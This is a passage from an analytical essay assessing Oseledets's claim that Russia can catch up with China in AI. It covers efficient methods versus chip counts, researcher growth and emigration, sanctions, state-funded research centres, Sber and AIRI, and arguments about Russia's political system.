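The obvious weakness in this argument is that companies with more chips can be efficient too, so a better method narrows the gap only until they copy it. Suppose a Chinese company has ten times as many GPUs as a Russian one. If the Russian company finds a method that gets twice as much out of each chip, the Chinese company's advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. Once the Chinese company adopts the method, its advantage is tenfold again.

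Other researchers can quickly copy CADENA's step-by-step method. Kabisov and colleagues released their first version in August 2026, and they put the code and parameters online for anyone to use. By October, *CADFather* (2026) had used the method as the starting point for a system that develops several candidate programs at once. In November, *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) introduced another system that issues one command at a time and checks what is still missing, using an ordinary Qwen model on local hardware. Oseledets wants Russian scientists to keep publishing, so he can't count on secrecy to slow the copying.

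General-purpose models are also improving on the same tasks. OpenAI's score on BenchCAD rose from 44% with GPT-5.5 to 71% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger gain than CADENA's lead over the newer model. A specialised method can therefore lose much of its advantage when the next large model comes out.

The best argument for efficiency as a substitute for chips is that many uses of AI require only a certain level of accuracy. Once a small model can answer questions about a hospital's records accurately enough, a competitor with 100,000 more GPUs can do little to improve on it. More efficient methods bring more tasks within reach of a country with few chips, even if every other country uses them too. Russian developers can also copy Chinese methods, as Sber has done with GigaChat. Research on small models doesn't need many chips either. Training the larger OCC-RAG model took 28 hours on eight H100s,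 so a team with eight H100s could repeat the run about 25 times in a month.

Efficiency is a good substitute for chips when running models and adapting them to particular jobs, but it doesn't go far towards training a frontier model, one that competes with the best in the world. CADENA and OCC-RAG both started from Alibaba's Qwen models, so Alibaba had already paid for the most expensive stage of training. Savkin and colleagues also used a large OpenAI model to write their questions and a larger Qwen model to write the reasoning. Their 28 hours covered only the last step, which depended on much bigger models that other companies had built with far more compute.

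GigaChat is better evidence on frontier training, since Sber trains it from scratch. Frolov told Feshchuk that Sber does its work perhaps 100 times more cheaply, but he didn't break the figure down or name the company he was comparing it with. The improvement from GigaChat 3.1 Ultra to 3.5 Ultra is easier to assess. The newer model scores much higher on average, although it has 38% fewer parameters and uses 22% fewer for each token. AIRI's small models may also help, because Sber used artificial data produced with them to train a later model, GigaChat 4 Ultra. Gains like these show that Russian developers can do a lot with the chips they have. To catch up with China, though, they would have to keep finding such gains faster than Chinese developers, who can run more experiments.

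## Researchers, state programmes and Sber's backing

Oseledets's case also depends on how many good researchers Russia has to develop new methods. He told Склюев that he roughly estimated the number of AI specialists had grown tenfold since 2021. Вести.ru reported that at the youth festival in Yekaterinburg he said the number had "probably" grown tenfold, and credited a government programme supporting AI research centres that began in 2021. He didn't explain whom he was counting as a specialist.

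Tenfold growth in five years is about 58% a year. For comparison, the number of Russian AI papers grew 2.6-fold from 2011–2015 to 2016–2020, according to *Россия и Москва в гонке за искусственный интеллект* (2021), an analysis by the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university. That was twice the world average, but Russia still ranked only 17th, with 4,800 papers. The number of papers is an imperfect measure of the number of people working in the field, and the HSE figures end in 2020, when Oseledets's begin.

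The number of researchers across all fields in Russia fell from 98 per 10,000 employed people in 2020 to 92 in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet citing HSE data. Most of the new AI specialists must therefore be students, company employees or scientists who moved from other fields. If a physicist who now uses neural networks to speed up simulations counts as an AI researcher, a tenfold rise from a small base is believable. Far fewer people can train a large foundation model, and their number is hard to infer from his estimate.

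There is better evidence that Russia is good at finding talented teenagers. In 2026 it won seven gold medals and came first in the team ranking at the international AI olympiad for school students, according to *Ученые и преподаватели, создающие фундаментальную базу и кадровый резерв* (2026), another article in Vedomosti&. The final had 465 contestants from 105 countries.

Oseledets also expects AI to make each scientist more productive. AIRI and two universities, Innopolis and ITMO, have built a system of agents that can read the literature on a problem, run experiments on cloud servers and write a paper. He thinks small groups will be able to do work that once took an institute, though people will still have to propose hypotheses and understand the results. This could help a country short of researchers, but the experiments still need compute, and foreign laboratories have agents too.

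### Who is leaving

Asked how serious the brain drain is, Oseledets replied that some people leave and always have. The interview also covers researchers who move into business, which is a smaller loss to the country than emigration, since someone who leaves a university for Sber may end up working on GigaChat.

Lovakov (2025) provides the most useful measurement in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*. Lovakov used Scopus, a large publication database, and counted researchers as having moved when the country where they were most often based changed. Russia had a net loss of about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024. Computer science and mathematics were among the worst-hit fields. Germany, the United States and Switzerland took most of the emigrants.

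A loss of 0.8% a year is roughly 2.4% over the three years, so emigration could not offset even modest growth. The rate is still high by Russian standards. Goble (2025), in *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years*, relays press coverage of an HSE study with the same figure, almost certainly Lovakov's. According to that coverage, departures had slowed since 2022 but Russia had not regained its leading scholars. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences had claimed instead that those who left in 2022 were returning in large numbers and the threat had passed.

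Olga Orlova lends his view some support, although she heads T-invariant, which is highly critical of the Russian government. In *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (2026), she describes a significant return flow of scientists, which she attributes to scarce Western academic jobs and the visa restrictions and long security checks Russians face. She cites estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists have left, and considers the effect minor for the country as a whole. Novaya Gazeta Europe's earlier *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) counted at least 2,500 departures in the first two years of the war.

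But "it has always been so" leaves out the scientists who used to come to Russia. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) cites earlier research showing that Russia's exchange of scientists with other countries was fairly balanced before the full-scale war. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that foreigners' share of the scholars working in Russia fell from 7% in 2021 to 2% in 2023.

Losses also vary by institution, which national averages don't show. Orlova reports that about 30% of the staff in certain laboratories at top universities have changed affiliation. In November 2026 T-invariant published a count of researchers who had left the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), where Oseledets studied. BlackSeaNews summarised it in *Четверть ученых попавшего под санкции МФТИ уехала за границу* (2026). At least 129 of the 577 researchers (22%) who worked in five of MIPT's schools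 at the end of 2021 have emigrated. The median emigrant had 1,090 citations, compared with 391 for those who stayed in Russia.

Sanctions distort part of this comparison. About 40% of the researchers still at MIPT published nothing indexed in Scopus from 2024 to 2026, but a former laboratory head there said foreign publishers are wary of papers from a sanctioned university. Some staff now sign their work as members of a "Moscow Center for Advanced Studies", which has no website. The count of emigrants is also only indirect evidence about AI, because 98 of the 129 came from the schools of physics and of biological and medical physics.

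Even so, a country trying to catch up relies heavily on its best people, who can most easily get jobs abroad. Some Russian politicians are more worried than Oseledets. In Накануне.RU's *Бородай* (2026), Alexander Borodai, a member of parliament, called the departure of talented young people a big problem.

### Contacts with foreign science

Oseledets named Yuri Kuratov, Aydar Bulatov and Mikhail Burtsev as examples of Russian scientists whose results people use around the world. Their paper *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) gave language models a small memory that carries information from one segment of a long text to the next. They and their colleagues later created BABILong, which tests whether models can answer questions that depend on facts scattered through a very long text.

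The 2024 BABILong paper listed Kuratov and Bulatov at Russian institutions and Burtsev at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. Burtsev, one of Oseledets's three examples of Russian strength, was therefore working in Britain. He was still publishing with colleagues in Russia, which fits Oseledets's claim that Russian science is not isolated.

Oseledets says that not all foreign colleagues support the sanctions. But by April 2026, 55 Russian research and educational organisations were on at least one Western sanctions list, according to Orlova. They include Skoltech and MIPT, and since August 2022 it has been illegal for American citizens to cooperate with either. The Russian academy estimated that the country had lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based scientific literature. This loss matters less in AI than in most subjects, because AI researchers usually post their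 papers online for free.

Conferences matter more, since AI researchers publish much of their best work there. The number of conference papers with at least one Russian author, across all fields, fell from 35,000 in 2021 to 20,000 in 2022, according to the analysis site Re: Russia (2024). But AIRI more than doubled its papers at highly ranked conferences in 2024. AIRI's experience may make Oseledets more optimistic than researchers elsewhere in the country.

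China has replaced some of the lost contacts. Orlova reports that by 2026 Chinese co-authors accounted for 22% of Russia's joint publications in Scopus, the largest share of any country. CNews' *НИУ ВШЭ и китайский SLAI разработают технологии генеративного ИИ нового поколения* (2026) reports that HSE and an institute in Shenzhen agreed in December to develop generative AI together.

Since June 2025, Russian law has required approval from the FSB, the security service, before foreigners can take part in research on an official list of subjects. Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them charged with treason. A researcher deciding whether to write to a colleague abroad has to consider the Russian authorities as well as foreign ones. Oseledets mentioned only sanctions in his answer on isolation.

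According to Белый (2026), in *Экспортное мнение*, an HSE study found that Russia leads in theoretical computer science and that speech technology and computer vision have become the country's most advanced areas of AI research. This supports Oseledets's confidence in Russian mathematics, but is weaker support for the parity forecast, which is about large language models.

### The state research centres

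The first six centres in the programme that Oseledets credits, selected in 2021, were Skoltech, MIPT, HSE, ITMO, Innopolis and the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming. Each could receive up to 1 billion roubles, then about $14 million, through 2024, according to ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021). Including money from outside the state budget, the total came to 7 billion roubles.

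Officials presented plans for a second round in March 2023, and a third followed in June 2025. HSE's *AI Research Centre* lists the third round's seven winners as the original six and Moscow State University. According to Skoltech (2025), each gets about 301 million roubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026. Industrial partners must add at least 30% of the budget each year. ITMO received 340 million roubles from its partners, which include Sber and the oil company Tatneft.

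The state's share of the third round is about 4.7 billion roubles over two years. This money is useful for salaries and small experiments but buys little hardware. One centre's grant of 676 million roubles was worth roughly $9.5 million at the exchange rate of spring 2026. At $1 million for an AI server, the lowest price in Russia this year, the whole grant would buy nine servers with 72 GPUs in total and leave almost nothing for staff to use them.

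The centres' subjects suit these budgets. HSE's centre, for example, works on making large models cheaper to train, run and adapt, which is what Oseledets wants Russian researchers to do. The programme's contribution to the growth in AI research is harder to judge. The number of Russian AI papers was already rising before it started, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 drew people into the field worldwide. A fair test would compare the funded universities with similar ones outside the programme, but Oseledets offered no such comparison.

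### What Sber gets from AIRI

AIRI was not among the winners in 2021 or 2025. Its known supporters are mostly companies, and Sber is by far the most prominent. Sber lists AI, robotics and quantum technology as its research priorities in Коммерсантъ's *Андрей Белевцев* (2026), and it has its own AI and robotics teams. AIRI gives Sber access to a wider group of scientists, who publish with Sber's researchers and work with them on projects such as CADENA.

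The medical system with 16 agents shows how both AIRI and Sber benefit. Oseledets argues that an archive of data isn't enough to build AI for industry, because developers also need to know how a specialist weighs constraints, makes mistakes and corrects them. AIRI got to see its system in use at SberHealth, and Sber got a working product.

Sber also gets a chance to recruit. In summer 2026 AIRI brought 84 young researchers together with 63 scientists and mentors at a school in southern Russia. Sber and the classified-ads company Avito supported the school, and staff from both gave career advice. Maxim Eremenko, a Sber vice-president, said in Российская газета's *Молодые ученые из 10 регионов представили 32 проекта по ИИ* (2026) that the participants could assess their prospects at the company.

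AIRI's consulting service could bring in more business partners. A company brings an idea, and researchers judge whether a suitable method exists, what data and computing it would need and whether a trial is worth running. Oseledets says the service helps close the gap between a scientific prototype and the finished product a company expects. It also gives AIRI another reason to choose problems that have a customer. This is good for applications but may leave less time for fundamental work on strong AI, which he has called AIRI's main goal.

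### The AI faculty at Moscow State University

Oseledets's other source of new researchers is the university faculty he runs, which held its launch event on 21 April 2026. He wants its students to learn mathematics alongside programming from the start and to join research projects in their first years. The teachers' average age is 30.

The faculty offered 36 bachelor's places and 36 master's places, with the state paying for 20 of each. The bachelor's course had 2,547 applicants, or 127 for each state-funded place and 71 for each place overall. The faculty is too new to help Russia catch up by the end of 2027, because master's students who started in autumn 2026 will normally graduate in 2028, and bachelor's students in 2030.

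According to T-invariant, the faculty completes a closed system under Katerina Tikhonova, one of Putin's daughters, who directs the university's AI institute. The system also includes a research centre and the supercomputer MSU-270. Billionaire Oleg Deripaska's foundation supports the faculty, and the state bank VTB works with the institute. A member of the Academy of Sciences told the outlet that the university could have taught AI in its existing faculties of mathematics and computing, and compared creating a new one to a "turf war".

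T-invariant also warns that much of the research could have military or police uses. Researchers at the university's joint campus in Shenzhen have worked on drones and on a system that looks for signs of psychological disorders in how people walk.

The outlet doesn't name the critics, which is understandable given the risks they face, but this makes their accounts hard to check. Their objection to a separate faculty is partly a matter of taste, since many universities have created one for AI. The complaint about access is more serious. If only a small circle can use the university's best machine, many of its strong mathematicians can't test their ideas on large models, and Oseledets's whole case depends on such people.

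### Sovereign models

The government also plans to give some Russian models official status. Digital minister Shadaev expects at least two "sovereign" models and a larger number of "national" ones, with the first candidates in spring 2027, according to RB.RU's *В России появится нескольких суверенных ИИ-моделей* (2026). He presented the plan as a way to ensure competition.

Whether an adapted Chinese model can qualify is important for Oseledets's argument, because if it can, the status won't show that its holder knows how to build a model from scratch.

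Official status could bring a developer steady customers, especially if state bodies prefer the models on the list. It could also protect a mediocre model from better competitors. The state also wants control over how people use AI. Orlova describes a draft law that would require users to follow Russian law when using AI services and forbid them to bypass a model's built-in restrictions. She regards it as a way to legalise censorship.

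### Does the backing help?

The economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that state backing can't make up for Russia's political system. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published the essay. Kiselev writes that innovators everywhere threaten established elites. Where a small circle holds all the power and the courts don't protect property, the elite can take over or block a successful business. People with good ideas then have less reason to develop them at home, and the country's technology stagnates.

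Kiselev's best Russian example is VK, which runs the country's main social network. It has state support and little competition, yet its shares lost more than 80% of their value in five years. Meanwhile Nebius, a Netherlands-based company set up by Yandex's founder, signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev also points to Iran, where sanctions helped local technology companies grow in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them. He describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector.

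Concentrated power isn't enough to cause stagnation, because a small circle also holds power in China, where companies build some of the best models in the world. Kiselev's argument is more convincing as an account of Russia's particular handicaps, such as weak property rights, a small market and the loss of entrepreneurs. China has a far larger market, and several big companies and start-ups compete to build the best model there, while few Russian companies besides Sber and Yandex can afford to try.

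Much of Kiselev's evidence is also about business, while Oseledets is talking about research. A country can produce good mathematics and good models without producing a profitable AI company, just as the Soviet Union built good rockets without a profitable rocket industry. Oseledets can point to AIRI's growing list of publications and, even if GigaChat is a niche product, to GigaChat 3.5's results, which were close to those of a strong Chinese model. These achievements came after 2022, when Kiselev's theory would lead us to expect decline.

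But developing frontier AI costs much more than research grants provide, and a company selling mainly to one country's state sector will struggle to earn the money. American and Chinese developers can spread the cost of a new model over far more customers. Sber can cover some of the shortfall from its banking profits for as long as its managers and the state, its majority owner, think the expense is worthwhile.

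Relying on so few backers also leaves the field vulnerable to their decisions. Sber helps fund university centres, supports AIRI and builds the main home-grown model, so if it chose the wrong direction, much of the field would be affected. The state can also change a research institution's purpose quickly. Skoltech, where Oseledets built much of his career, began as a university with close ties to American science. It now belongs to the state development corporation VEB.RF and has new leaders and a programme built around AI, robotics and drones, according to T-invariant's *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force*. The change may bring its AI researchers more money, but they will find it harder to keep the international contacts that Oseledets wants to preserve.
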